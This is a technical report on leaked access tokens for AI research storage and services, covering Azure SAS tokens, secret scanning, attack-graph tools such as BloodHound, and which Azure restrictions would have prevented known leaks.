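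Weights & Biases' *How can I rotate or revoke access?* tells users to create a new key, update their scripts to use it, and only then remove the old one. This order suits routine replacement because the scripts keep running. If the key has leaked, however, a stranger keeps access until the user has found and updated every script, so deleting the key first and then repairing the scripts is safer.

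### Who hears about a leaked key

GitHub scans public repositories for free. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns and describes different ways of dealing with a match:

| Response | Who hears about it | What happens to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Push protection | The person uploading the code | It stays out of the repository unless that person overrides the block |
| User alert | The people who manage the repository | It works until somebody cancels it |
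| Partner alert | The company that issued it | The company decides |

GitHub can send a partner alert only if the token's issuer has joined its programme. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* explains that the issuer supplies a pattern describing its keys and a web address for reports. When GitHub finds a match in public, it sends the key to that address, usually with a link to where it appeared. GitHub recommends that the issuer treat every such key as compromised, but lets the issuer decide how to respond.

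Some companies cancel leaked keys at once. When OpenAI joined in 2021, GitHub (2021) said that detecting and cancelling a key would take a few seconds. Anthropic also deactivates any of its keys that GitHub finds in a public repository and emails the user. If xAI had had such an arrangement in March 2025, its key could have stopped working that day, whether or not the employee read any email.

Other companies only send a warning. When the cloud company Volcengine joined, GitHub (2024) said that Volcengine would email users "without making any changes to the tokens". Wiz reports that most companies in the programme don't cancel keys automatically, because they don't want to disrupt their customers' systems. This concern is reasonable, because an issuer can't tell whether a key belongs to an abandoned experiment or a product with thousands of users. But only the customer can then end the access,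 and GitGuardian's retest suggests that many customers don't.

Microsoft would find it harder to decide whether to cancel a leaked account SAS token, because cancelling one also cancels others. Blocking the upload that would expose the token avoids this problem. GitHub added Azure SAS tokens to push protection, which blocks such uploads, in autumn 2025, two years after Microsoft disclosed its leak.

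#### Keys that scanners miss

None of this happens if the scanner doesn't recognise the key. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in public commits in 2025, but GitHub didn't add a detector for them until August or September. Before then, GitHub would have given no specific warning to someone who published a DeepSeek key.

Wiz found that popular scanners missed large numbers of leaked keys for other Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. It argues that Western scanning companies have overlooked these services, even though many people who use them publish code on GitHub.

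GitHub may also recognise a key without telling the company that issued it. GitHub's list shows that keys for Airtable, an online database service, produce user alerts but no partner alerts. Some services require two credentials, and according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, GitHub raises an alert only if both are in the same file. This reduces false alarms but misses leaks where a researcher publishes one credential in a script and the other in a settings file.

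Secret scanning coverage does improve. GitHub announced in *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) that it would block one type of Volcengine key by default, including in free public repositories. But detection helps little if people dismiss the findings, as happened with the Microsoft link.

### Warnings that nobody answers

When no automatic system cancels a key, somebody has to persuade its owner to cancel it. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million warning emails in 2025, roughly one for every 11 secrets it found, though a single email may cover several secrets. GitGuardian doesn't report how many people cancelled a credential after receiving one.

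Contacting companies directly is slower and often fails too, as it did for almost half of Wiz's reports to the Forbes AI 50. Many of the companies had no official way to receive such reports, and some did not fix the problem. Wiz had even less success with small start-ups in its earlier study. It contacted founders and employees by email and on social media, and the vast majority of its first messages went unanswered.

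Some of this silence is understandable, because an unexpected message about a leaked password from a company that sells security products looks like advertising or attempted fraud. A small start-up may have nobody whose job is to tell the difference. Larger companies can be slow too. xAI, for example, asked for a second report. ElevenLabs, an AI voice company on the Forbes list, fixed its leak promptly after Wiz reported a key in one of its configuration files.

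GitGuardian had a similar experience outside AI. Working with Google, it searched a million leaked private keys for ones that matched the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. GitGuardian then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates and can cancel them without waiting for the website's owner. All the affected certificates were eventually revoked.

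## Why identity-based attack graphs miss these tokens

Security teams at large companies use an identity-based attack graph to find out who can reach the files they most want to protect, because nobody can work that out by reading through lists of roles. The graph maps users, services and resources, and its links show who can gain control of what. A 2022 graph of Microsoft's cloud accounts would probably have shown a few employees and programs with access to the robust-models storage account, even though anyone who had read the project's GitHub page could open it.

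### How the software builds a graph

The security company SpecterOps makes BloodHound, a widely used attack-graph program. A separate program, AzureHound, collects the data. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, AzureHound queries two of Microsoft's programming interfaces and writes the results to a file, which BloodHound turns into a graph.

SpecterOps' *Keeping a Short Leash* (2026) lists every type of request that AzureHound makes. Seventeen go to the interface for identities, which covers users, groups, applications and their roles. Another 17 go to the interface for resources, which covers virtual machines, key vaults (stores for passwords and keys), storage accounts and many other resources. AzureHound also retrieves who holds which role on each resource.

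In the graph, each user, program or resource is a node, and each way of gaining control is a link. SpecterOps documents links for group membership, the ability to reset someone's password, administrator access to a virtual machine, and the managed identity that a machine can use. BloodHound searches for chains of links, called attack paths.

For example, suppose a student assistant can reset an engineer's password. The engineer belongs to a group that administers a virtual machine, and the machine has a managed identity that can read a key vault. The student isn't on the vault's list of roles, but she can reset the password, sign in as the engineer, take over the machine and read the vault. A program can quickly find such chains, which people rarely notice by themselves.

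Intruders use the software too. Unit 42 names three groups that ran AzureHound after breaking into a company, including one backed by Iran and one that spreads ransomware. For both defenders and intruders, a path has to start at a node, usually an account an attacker has taken over. This works well for stolen passwords, but someone with a shared-access link doesn't need an account at the company.

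AzureHound collects information about resources without reading their contents. For a key vault, it records who has access but cannot read the secrets, according to SpecterOps' *AzureHound Data Collection and Permissions*. For storage, it lists the accounts and their containers. None of its 34 request types fetches an account key, and none could fetch a list of SAS tokens, because Azure doesn't keep one.

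Not collecting the keys limits the damage if AzureHound's own credentials are stolen. SpecterOps recommends giving AzureHound a role with 16 read permissions, so that a thief with its credentials could map the company's systems but not change anything. If AzureHound could also read account keys, the thief could open every storage account it had mapped.

A graph can also be incomplete because AzureHound lacks access. SpecterOps warns that the tool collects data only from the parts of Azure where it has a role, and that it logs no error for the rest. If a research group keeps its storage in a part that AzureHound can't read, the group's storage accounts will be missing from the graph. An administrator can fix this by giving AzureHound a role over the whole company, but the graph still wouldn't show any tokens.

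### A small graph of a research account

Take the invented account "visionlab" again, with its public models and its "staff-backups" container. A researcher can read the account key because she has the Contributor role. A training service loads checkpoints every night with its managed identity. It needs only the models, but an administrator was in a hurry and let it read the whole account. An outsider has no role at all. The graph looks like this:

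```
From                Link            To
researcher          may read        account key
account key         opens           visionlab
training service    signs in as     managed identity
managed identity    may read        visionlab
visionlab           contains        staff-backups
outsider            (no links)
```

To find out who can reach the backups, the software follows the links backwards from "staff-backups" to "visionlab", then to the account key and the managed identity, and finally to the researcher and the training service. The training service does not need to read the backups, so the administrator can now give it a narrower role.

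Drawing even this much in BloodHound would take some extra work. Its built-in Azure nodes, as SpecterOps listed them in May 2026, include virtual machines, key vaults and function apps but not storage accounts. SpecterOps' *Release Summary*, which runs to 16 November 2026, doesn't announce a storage account node either. BloodHound has a link for reading keys, but only for keys in a key vault. Users can add their own nodes and links with OpenGraph, which SpecterOps' *Beyond AD. Beyond Azure. Beyond Limits* says can take data from any platform. The example assumes somebody has done this.

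Now suppose the researcher, like Microsoft's researchers, signs an account SAS with full control of "visionlab" and pastes it into a public GitHub page. The outsider can read, change and delete the backups. The administrator runs AzureHound again, repeats the search and gets the same two names. AzureHound has nothing new to collect because signing the token didn't create an identity, assign a role or change a setting.

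If she had instead opened the container to the public in Azure's settings, Azure would have stored that choice with the container, and a graph could include a link from everyone to the backups. The published token gives strangers more access than that setting would, but the container still looks private.

### Reach through roles and reach through tokens

The true answer to the administrator's question combines two sets of people and programs:

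true reach = reach through roles ∪ holders of every live token

The symbol ∪ means everyone in either set. Reach through roles includes anyone, like the student assistant, who can get to the files by a chain of links. The holders are everyone with a copy of a working token that opens the files. The account key counts as a token here because it also works for anyone with a copy.

Before the researcher published her token, she was its only holder and already had access through her role, so the graph correctly showed who could reach the storage. Publishing the token gave access to everyone who read the page but changed no roles, so the graph did not show the new access.

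To list the holders, the administrator would have to know which tokens exist and who has a copy of each, and Azure can't provide either list. Even after finding the token, the administrator can't tell who has copied it from a public page. The only safe assumption is that everyone has, which the graph can show as a single link from "everyone" to the storage account.

A graph made only from roles therefore shows the minimum access that exists. If it includes a path from the training service to the backups, the administrator should take that path seriously, but the lack of a path from the outsider means only that the outsider has no way in through roles.

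### Unrecorded tokens and tokens recorded elsewhere

Account SAS tokens are missing from the graph because there is no record of them to collect, so giving AzureHound more permissions wouldn't help. User delegation SAS tokens are missing too, because Azure issues the signing key but doesn't keep a list of the tokens people sign with it.

Hugging Face and Weights & Biases record their tokens, but AzureHound queries only Microsoft services. If a lab publishes its models on Hugging Face, an Azure graph contains neither the token nor the models, so it can't show who could replace the models.

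This second gap is easier to close, as BloodHound's treatment of GitHub shows. BloodHound represents GitHub's newer, fine-grained access tokens as nodes, each of which SpecterOps says is linked to its owner and to the repositories it opens. In October 2026, SpecterOps added an inventory of the older "classic" tokens for GitHub's enterprise customers, with their owners and permissions. Like shared-access tokens, these are bearer tokens, but BloodHound can include them because GitHub keeps a record of them that administrators can read.

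Somebody could build the same thing for AI services. Hugging Face now shows administrators on its paid plans which tokens have access to their organisation, and Weights & Biases shows administrators who owns each key. SpecterOps' release notes describe collectors for GitHub, the sign-in service Okta, and Jamf, which manages Apple devices. *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the paid edition gained support for Amazon's cloud and for AI agent identities in July. Neither source mentions a collector for a model hub or an experiment tracker.

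If a company did write one for Hugging Face, the graph could show that a token from a researcher's weekend project can replace the company's best-known model. But many of her colleagues would have similar tokens. Hugging Face records each token's owner but can't know who else has a copy, so a token she had published would look the same as one that had never left her laptop.

### Drawing the right to read account keys

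One objection is that a graph doesn't need to include tokens if it includes everyone who can make them. For an account SAS, these are mainly the people who can read the account key. Azure calls this right listKeys, and the example already includes it as the link from the researcher to the key.

An attack graph is more useful if it links users who can retrieve a storage account's key to the data in that account, because Azure's roles alone are misleading. Tenable's *Access Keys* (2021) explains that Azure separates permission to manage a resource from permission to use the data in it. Azure treats listKeys, which retrieves the key, as a management permission, even though the key gives access to all the data. The Contributor role includes listKeys but no data permissions. Tenable gave a test user this role, and the user could browse the stored files in Azure's web portal, which used the account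 key by default. When the user switched to signing in under their own identity, Azure refused access to the same files.

Orca Security, a cloud security software company, describes a similar mistake. An administrator who wants to let someone read files but not change them might create a role with listKeys and read-only access to data. The read-only limit has no effect, because the account key also allows writing. A graph based on data permissions would show anyone with this role as a reader and would leave out a Contributor altogether.

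Many built-in and custom roles use this right to give people access to stored data, according to *New toxic combination of default and common configurations in Azure*, a guide from JupiterOne, another security company. Orca alerts its customers when it finds such roles.

But the listKeys link shows only who could make a token, and the Microsoft leak shows why that isn't enough. If the researchers' roles stayed the same, graphs of the storage account from 19 July 2020, 1 January 2022 and 25 June 2023 would have identical listKeys links. Yet strangers could read the backups only on the second date, because nobody had published the token by the first and Microsoft had just cancelled it by the third.

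The link can also disappear too early. Say the researcher leaves the company and an administrator removes her role. The new graph has no path from her to the backups, so an administrator who checks it will wrongly conclude that she can't open them. Until somebody replaces the account key, she can still open the backups if she kept a copy of the key, and so can anyone with a token she signed.

These links do help administrators decide where to look. A storage account is more likely to have forgotten tokens if 60 people can read its key than if two can, and the graph shows administrators whom to ask.

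### Treating every account that accepts keys as exposed

A more cautious administrator could link "everyone" to every storage account that accepts account keys. This rule covers every usable account SAS, because Azure rejects an account SAS if the storage account doesn't accept keys. It misses some user delegation SAS tokens, which can work even on accounts that don't accept keys.

A rule that flags every storage account that accepts keys produces too many false alarms. When Orca published its research, new storage accounts accepted keys by default. Suppose a company has 400 storage accounts, of which 380 accept keys and two have a dangerous token exposed in public. The rule flags all 380, so 378 of its warnings are false. The graph then shows that "everyone" can reach nearly all of the company's storage, so the administrator can't use it to decide what to fix first. The list of 380 accounts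 is still useful for a project to turn keys off, but a company can make that list without a graph.

A narrower search might work better for tokens in public code. Unit 42 notes that a storage account's name is normally part of its web address, and AzureHound collects the names. A company could search public code for the addresses of its own storage accounts and then examine any token attached to them. This would have found "robustnessws4285631339" on GitHub whether or not a scanner flagged the link as suspicious. Many of the results would be harmless downloads, and the search would miss tokens elsewhere, but there should be far fewer than 380 accounts to check.

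### What logs show about tokens

Azure's activity log records management requests, including requests to read an account key. Microsoft's *AZT605.1*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes a query that administrators can use to find these key requests. The results don't establish who has been making tokens.

But most of these events have innocent explanations. In its notes for the security-monitoring alert *Azure Storage Account Keys Accessed by Privileged User*, Elastic warns that administrators often read the keys when they set up a new storage account. Orca adds that Azure can log the same event when someone opens a storage account in the web portal. The researcher might appear in the log dozens of times without having signed anything, or she might have read the key once, years ago, and signed every token since with her copy.

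Elastic also advises companies to move programs from account keys to SAS tokens or Microsoft's sign-in service. A narrow token is safer than an account key, which gives access to everything in the storage account. But a company that follows this advice by issuing account SAS tokens will have more credentials that don't appear on any list, whereas programs that use the sign-in service will appear in the graph.

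If the owner has turned on the separate log of file requests, the administrator can also see which tokens people are using and what those tokens allow.

In Microsoft's case, researchers were using the public token to download models, so a log would probably have contained requests from many unfamiliar networks, all made with a token that could also delete files. An administrator who checked the log could have discovered the problem without knowing about the GitHub page.

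Logs are much less help with a token that nobody uses. If the researcher leaves one in an old notebook, the first request in the log may come from a thief. The log identifies users of an account SAS only by details such as their network address, and it can't show who has a copy but hasn't tried it yet. Adding a node for every token in the log would improve the graph, but the list of holders would still be incomplete.

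### SecretHound

Since late 2025, SpecterOps has released tools that add leaked credentials to the graph directly. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) introduces one of them, SecretHound. Crandell is a SpecterOps consultant who tests clients' security by attacking them with their permission. In one test, his team obtained a GitHub token with administrator rights and used it to read the client's secret-scanning alerts, which contained the leaked credentials in full. Some still worked, and the team used one for a Google Cloud service account to reach its target.

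Crandell had trouble drawing the attack afterwards. Links between platforms had usually led from one system to just one other, but the alerts held credentials for many platforms at once. A colleague called the alerts a "credential watering hole". Crandell's other examples include password managers, wikis and shared folders of configuration files.

SecretHound converts secret scan results into nodes and links for BloodHound. Its only link type, "ContainsCredentialsFor", runs from the place where the scanner found a secret to the platform the secret is for. By default, it can match secrets to 141 technologies, according to SpecterOps, and it assigns generic secrets to a catch-all node.

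Suppose a scanner finds the researcher's SAS on the lab's GitHub page. SecretHound could add this link:

```
From            Link                        To
public page     contains credentials for    Azure
```

Anyone can read the page, so the administrator adds a link in the graph from the outsider to the page. The graph now shows a path from the outsider to Azure that no search of roles could have found.

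The path doesn't yet lead to the backups. Crandell matches each leaked credential to an identity on the other platform, such as a user or a service account. That works for a password, but an account SAS opens a storage account without signing anyone in, so somebody has to add a link from the token to "visionlab". The account's name is in the web address if the scanner found the whole address, but if the researcher had pasted only the token, the administrator would have to work out which account it opens.

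The graph's single type of link is a bigger limitation. A read-only token for the public models would get the same link as a token with full control of the account, even though the lab wants outsiders to have the read-only one. When Microsoft replaced an over-permissive PC Manager token with a read-only one, it removed the danger, but the graph would have looked the same before and after. A more useful program would read the scope, permissions and expiry date from the SAS, or query Hugging Face about one of its tokens.

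SecretHound also can't draw a token that the scanner missed, and it probably wouldn't draw one if somebody had removed the finding from the results. But a graph that included the token's full scope would have shown a path from the public to two employees' backups, and Microsoft might then not have dismissed its own scan's finding as a false positive.

### BloodHound's GitHub extension

SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) announced an extension in March that covers much more of GitHub, including users, repositories, stored secrets, access tokens and secret-scanning alerts. It also covers the trust relationships that let an automated GitHub job sign in to Azure or Amazon's cloud without a stored password.

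The announcement describes an intrusion, first reported by Google, that suits this kind of graph. Attackers who had broken into a GitHub account took a second access token from a stored secret. They used that token and the company's trust relationship between GitHub and Amazon's cloud to get into its production systems. GitHub keeps records of its stored secrets, and the companies involved can look up the trust relationship, so BloodHound could have drawn most of this path beforehand.

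The extension is less useful for "visionlab". SpecterOps represents each secret-scanning alert as a node, so the researcher's SAS would appear in the graph if GitHub recognised it. But SpecterOps says the extension links an alert to the access the token gives only if the token is a GitHub personal access token, the alert is still open and GitHub confirms that the token works. Alerts about Azure, Hugging Face or Weights & Biases tokens have no such link, so the path stops before the storage account.

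The extension does include links for people who can read an alert because, as SpecterOps notes, the alert reveals the secret. In the example, the graph therefore shows that a few of the lab's GitHub administrators could see the leaked SAS, but it has no link for the outsider, who can read the same SAS on the public page.

An attack graph works much better for tokens in private code. If the researcher had put the SAS in a private repository, the graph would show who could read that repository, and those people are the most likely to have the token. An administrator could then use SecretHound's approach to link the repository to "visionlab", and the graph would answer most of the question about the backups.

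SpecterOps says the extension collects data about a company's GitHub organisation. That organisation doesn't include employees' personal repositories, where Wiz found more than half of the credentials that could affect companies. A graph of xAI's GitHub organisation might therefore have left out the repository containing the key that leaked in March 2025.

### Graphs that attach secrets found by scanning

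Other tools search computers for credentials and add what they find to a graph. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes AIHound, which looks for keys belonging to AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor and exports them to BloodHound. It adds nine kinds of node, including configuration files, AI services and stores of models or training data.

A tool like this could link a configuration file on the researcher's laptop to the key in it, and the key to the service it opens. The administrator would then see that anyone who took over the laptop could also reach that service. But the tool would have to recognise the key, and it wouldn't find a copy the researcher had published elsewhere.

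Some cloud security products scan a company's virtual machines and storage in a similar way. If the researcher had saved the SAS in a notebook on a training machine, such a product could link the machine to "visionlab". It would still miss the copy on GitHub unless it also scanned public code.

Scanning could also show what else the backups put at risk. If a scanner found passwords in "staff-backups", like those in Microsoft's backups, the graph could link the container to the services those passwords open. But the scanner would need permission to read the backups, and anyone who took control of it could read them too. SpecterOps avoids this by keeping AzureHound from reading the contents of files and vaults.

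How much of the answer these tools can recover depends mostly on where the token is:

| Where the token is | What could find it | Holders the graph could show |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's public repository | A secret scanner that recognises it | Everyone |
| The lab's private repository | A secret scanner that recognises it | People who can read the repository |
| An employee's personal public repository | A scan of public code beyond the lab's own | Everyone |
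| A researcher's laptop | A scan of the laptop | Anyone who can take over the laptop |
| An email to a partner university | The storage logs, once someone uses it | Only those who have used it, by network address |

Email is an ordinary way to share a token, and it is the hardest case. The lab has good reason to let a partner university upload its results, but the partner's students may copy the token into their own scripts, on computers the lab can't scan. If logging is on, the lab will see uploads from the university's network, but it won't know how many people have the token or whether one of them has put it online.

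### How a missing link can hide a longer path

The examples so far have ended at stored files, but access to storage can lead further. In 2023, Orca found a path that starts with a storage account key and goes through Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs in response to events. Azure keeps the code for a group of these programs, called a function app, in a storage account, so anyone who can change the files there can change what the app does. If the app has a managed identity, the altered code can act with that identity's permissions.

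Orca showed that someone with only the storage key could go on to run commands on virtual machines that the key itself doesn't give access to. Microsoft told Orca that this was a consequence of the design, not a vulnerability, and that it planned better safeguards. Microsoft later took much the same position on the SAS feature after its own leak.

Suppose the lab has a second storage account, "visionlabjobs", which holds the code for a function app. The app's managed identity administers the lab's training machines. The path looks like this:

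```
From                Link                   To
outsider            has a token for        visionlabjobs
visionlabjobs       holds the code of      function app
function app        signs in as            managed identity
managed identity    administers            training machines
```

BloodHound has built-in nodes and links for the part of this path that runs from the function app to the training machines. The earlier part is missing because BloodHound has no node for the storage account and no record of the token. An administrator using it to check who could take over the training machines would find the function app and perhaps the people who manage it, but not the outsider.

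The missing link also makes "visionlabjobs" look unimportant. It contains a few small code files and no private data, so a token for it might seem much less urgent than one for the backups. If the administrator could see the whole path, they would probably want to cancel the "visionlabjobs" token first.

Orca describes the attack with an account key. An account SAS should also be enough if it allows writing to the part of the storage account that holds the function app's code, since the holder could change the same files. The token in the Microsoft leak allowed writing, but no source reports that the storage account held code for a function app.

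## Which restrictions would have prevented each leak

Administrators can't count on finding a dangerous token after it's created, so they have good reason to restrict which tokens people can create. Most of Azure's restrictions would have stopped strangers from reaching the backups in the Microsoft leak, but fewer would have stopped them from replacing the models.

To judge a safeguard, we have to guess how people would respond if it blocked them. Microsoft's researchers wanted to share the models with outsiders, so if Azure had refused their token, they would have looked for another way to share the files. In the tests below, we assume they would have kept as many of the token's faults as each safeguard allowed. We also use Azure's features as of 2026, some of which weren't available to the researchers.

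### Narrower tokens and separate accounts

The researchers could have made a service SAS that covered only the models' container and allowed only read access. This would have taken about as much work as making the token they used, and downloads would still have worked.

Limiting the token to one container would have protected the files in other containers, and making it read-only would have protected the models from being changed. The researchers needed both restrictions, and whoever creates a token has to set both correctly every time.

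Wiz also recommends keeping files shared with outsiders in a dedicated storage account. This would have protected the backups even if the token had still given strangers full control of that account until 2051. They could have deleted or replaced every model, but the backups would have been stored elsewhere.

A separate storage account for public releases protects private files even if the researchers know nothing about SAS tokens. The team has to copy each release into that account and keep everything else out. This takes some discipline, especially if the team's software saves work to another account by default and someone is tempted to publish from there.

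### Tokens that expire or that the owner can cancel

A stored access policy is a set of rules that Azure keeps with a container. According to Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies*, the owner can put the start time, expiry date and permissions in the policy and sign a service SAS that contains only the policy's name. Azure looks up the rules whenever someone uses the token. The owner can therefore immediately change every token that refers to the policy by editing it, or revoke them all by deleting it, without changing the account key.

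A stored access policy would have been useful in October 2021, when the first Microsoft token expired, because somebody could have extended the expiry date in the policy without changing the link on GitHub. In June 2023, Microsoft could have removed write permission without interrupting downloads. The backups would have been safe throughout if they had been in another container, because a policy applies to only one container. But strangers could still have replaced the models until somebody noticed the write permission.

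Each container can have only five policies. A lab that shares one container with eight universities can't give each its own policy, so cancelling one university's access may cut off another's.

A user delegation SAS, which doesn't depend on the account key, can cover at most one container and lasts no more than seven days. Microsoft now also lets the person creating the token restrict it to files under a particular path. The token's access is also limited by its creator's role, so a researcher with only the Contributor role, which includes no data permissions, couldn't use one to share any data. The same researcher could still use the account key to create a token that gives access to the whole storage account.

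An expiry policy sets a maximum lifetime for the tokens used on a storage account. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes two settings. The default, "Log", allows requests made with a token whose lifetime exceeds the limit, and records them if the owner has turned on logging. "Block" denies those requests. A version of the page from November 2024 called the limit only "recommended", so the option to block was probably added later.

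If Azure had been set to block tokens with a lifetime over seven days, it would have rejected the thirty-year token on first use. It would have rejected the PC Manager tokens under any limit, because Azure requires a start time when blocking is on and the links Trend Micro published have none. The people who made these tokens could still have signed new ones with the same scope and permissions by adding a start time and shortening the lifetime.

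Blocking long-lived tokens can interrupt legitimate work. Azure File Sync, which keeps office file servers and cloud storage synchronized, needs tokens that last at least three days, so an owner who enforced Microsoft's general recommendation of one hour or less would break it. Blocking also doesn't apply to a service SAS (shared access signature) with a stored access policy, so an owner can't combine these two safeguards, though Microsoft recommends both.

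Short lifetimes have another weakness when the link is public. The download stops working unless somebody keeps replacing the token on the project's page, and if they do replace it every week, a stranger who visits the page will always find one that works. A seven-day limit is much more useful for tokens in old notebooks and forgotten emails.

### Turning off account keys

The owner of a storage account can block the use of its account keys. Azure then rejects every account SAS and service SAS, including old, forgotten ones. According to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*, requests from signed-in users and user delegation SAS tokens still work.

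This is the strongest of Azure's settings against tokens like the one in the Microsoft leak, and it can also break the most. Some Azure services use account keys to reach storage and would lose access. People would lose access to files saved in Cloud Shell, Azure's command line in the browser. The Azure website uses the key by default to open shared network drives, so those can fail unless the owner has assigned the right roles.

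Owners can look for programs that still use the account key before disabling it. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* suggests checking storage metrics and logs over a representative period, then moving those programs to managed identities or user delegation SAS tokens. The logs record every kind of SAS under the same label, so a request that appears to depend on the account key may come from a token that would keep working after the key is disabled.

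A researcher with the Contributor role could turn the keys back on. An administrator can prevent this with Azure Policy, which imposes settings on many storage accounts at once. The relevant policy can stop people from re-enabling keys or creating new accounts that accept them, but it doesn't turn off keys on existing accounts by itself.

Microsoft has made account keys easier to avoid. Its *Azure Storage APIs gain Entra ID and RBAC support* (2025) announced that more storage operations accept sign-in through Entra ID, the company's identity service. But storage accounts still accept account keys until someone disables key access.

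Wiz also suggests that an administrator remove listKeys, the right to retrieve the account key, from researchers' roles and then replace the key. Replacing the key cancels old tokens and makes saved copies of the key useless. Removing the right first prevents researchers from retrieving the new key.

Programs that need the key can still use it, but they all have to receive the new one. Wiz says nobody can create new SAS tokens without the key, but Azure also has a management call that creates and returns an account SAS for anyone with permission to use the call, so the administrator also has to remove that permission.

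### How the safeguards compare

The table shows what each safeguard would have done by itself. "Limited" means that strangers would have had less time or could have reached fewer files. The table assumes that the backups and the models were in different containers. This is likely, because Wiz found several containers in the account, but nobody has confirmed it.

| Safeguard | Strangers reading Microsoft's backups | Strangers replacing the models | Strangers replacing PC Manager installers |
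|---|---|---|---|
| Token for one container | Prevented | No effect | No effect |
| Read-only token | No effect | Prevented | Prevented |
| Separate account for public files | Prevented | No effect | No effect |
| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Prevented | No effect | No effect |
| User delegation SAS | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| Expiry policy that logs | No effect | No effect | No effect |
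| Expiry policy that blocks after seven days | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Account keys turned off | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| listKeys blocked, then keys replaced | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| Public read-only container for released files | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

Turning off account keys is rated only "limited" for the models because a researcher could still have signed a user delegation SAS with write permission. The log-only expiry policy is rated "no effect" because it works only if somebody reads the logs and acts on them. Microsoft's own scan had already detected the link, but the finding did not lead to a fix.

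### A download link that lasts for years

People read a research paper for years, so its download link can't rely on a token that expires after seven days. Keeping the Microsoft link working from July 2020 to June 2023 would have taken 153 such tokens in a row.

A lab could set up a fixed web address where a program gives each visitor a newly signed, read-only token. PC Manager's website already had part of what this would need. Its download button led to a fixed short address that forwarded the browser to the storage link, so Microsoft could replace the token without editing the page. The lab would have to keep the program running for as long as anyone wanted the models, and the program would do nothing except give a token to everyone who asked.

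Since the models were meant for everyone, a public container would have been simpler. Azure lets anyone read the files in such a container without a token, so the link has no expiry date and doesn't allow writing. The link also works after the owner turns off account keys, so a lab could publish its models from an account that accepts neither an account SAS nor a service SAS.

Anything saved in the container later also becomes public. Microsoft recommends turning off anonymous access wherever possible and moving containers that need it into storage accounts reserved for that purpose. Following this advice would have protected the backups.

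Microsoft has also made public containers harder to create by accident. *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023) announced that new accounts would disallow anonymous access by default. The change reached Azure's website in September 2023, the same month Microsoft disclosed its leak. An owner now has to allow public access on the account and then on the container. This default is sensible, but it means that the safe way to publish a model now takes two settings changes, while signing an account SAS takes none.

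The other good option is a model hub, which the team seems to have chosen after the leak. On Hugging Face, outsiders can see which files are public, and the site keeps a history of changes. The team doesn't have to manage storage permissions, but anyone who obtains a write token for its repository can replace the models, as Lasso's findings in 2023 showed. After finishing a release, a team can remove this risk by deleting its upload token, because people don't need it to download the models.

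The hub is probably the better choice for most research groups, since they are less likely to keep workstation backups there. A public container makes more sense for files that an organisation must keep in its own storage.

### Hugging Face, Weights & Biases and xAI keys

A researcher can give her weekend project a fine-grained Hugging Face token with no access to her employer's models, so leaking the token would not endanger them. If she has to upload to one of the organisation's repositories, she can limit the token to that repository, but a stranger who finds it could still replace the models there.

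Weights & Biases offers fewer ways to restrict a key. A service account for one team would have stopped a leaked key from reaching an employee's other organisations, but the key could still have downloaded most of that team's training data. An upload-only key would have prevented those downloads. LangSmith has such a key for its own records, so the approach is practical for scripts that only report results, but it wouldn't suit a script that loads an earlier checkpoint from the tracker.

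A service account's key is still a bearer token, and it can leak from a notebook just as easily as a personal one.

Expiry dates would have helped against old leaks. If credentials had lasted at most one year, those from 2022 that GitGuardian found still working in 2026 would all have expired by the end of 2023. Expiry dates help less in the first days after a leak. A thirty-day limit would have disabled the first xAI key for at least half of the 60 days it stayed public, but the second key might still have worked the day after it appeared.

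A token can also expire halfway through a training run and stop it. If renewing tokens is a nuisance, people will ask for the longest lifetime they can get, as somebody did when the first Microsoft token expired.

| Safeguard | Changing organisations' models with Hugging Face tokens | Downloading training data with Weights & Biases keys | Querying xAI's private models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for only the repository, team or model needed | Limited | Limited | Limited |
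| Upload-only key | No effect | Prevented | Prevented, but useless for querying |
| Thirty-day expiry | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Short-lived credentials for automated jobs | Prevented for those jobs | Prevented for those jobs | Prevented for those jobs |

These cases are hypothetical, since not every service offers every safeguard. Weights & Biases, for example, does not describe an expiry date for its keys.

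### Credentials for verified programs

A program that never stores a long-lived key can't leak one. Suppose a lab uses GitHub to build a model package and publish it on Hugging Face. The lab first gives Hugging Face a rule naming the GitHub repository that may publish. Each release then goes like this:

1. GitHub starts the job and gives it a signed statement that identifies the repository and the job.
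2. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face.
3. Hugging Face checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the lab's rule.
4. If they match, Hugging Face issues a token that works for a short time.

The token is still a bearer token, so a thief could use it if the job printed it in a public log. But the thief would have to use it before it expired, and nobody would find a working copy in the repository three years later. Managed identities work similarly inside Azure, where the cloud provider verifies the program's identity.

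The rule for which repositories can publish needs care, because if it allows any repository in the lab's GitHub organisation, anyone who can run a job in a neglected repository can replace the lab's models. The attackers who got from GitHub into a company's Amazon systems used this kind of trust relationship.

This method suits scheduled jobs and build systems better than exploratory research. A student running a notebook on her own laptop has no cloud provider to confirm the notebook's identity, and Wiz found more leaked credentials in notebooks than in any other type of file. A short-lived key with narrow permissions is probably her most realistic protection.

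### Tokens that work only for their holder

Services can also make a stolen token useless by requiring proof that the sender is its proper holder. RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023, describes one method, called DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, the service ties the token to the public key. With every later request, the program sends the token and a fresh proof:

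proof = Sign(private key, request method + web address + time + unique number + hash of the token)

The service checks the signature with the public key tied to the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and matches the request. A thief who copies the proof can't use it for a different address, and because each proof contains a unique number, the service can reject one that has already been used.

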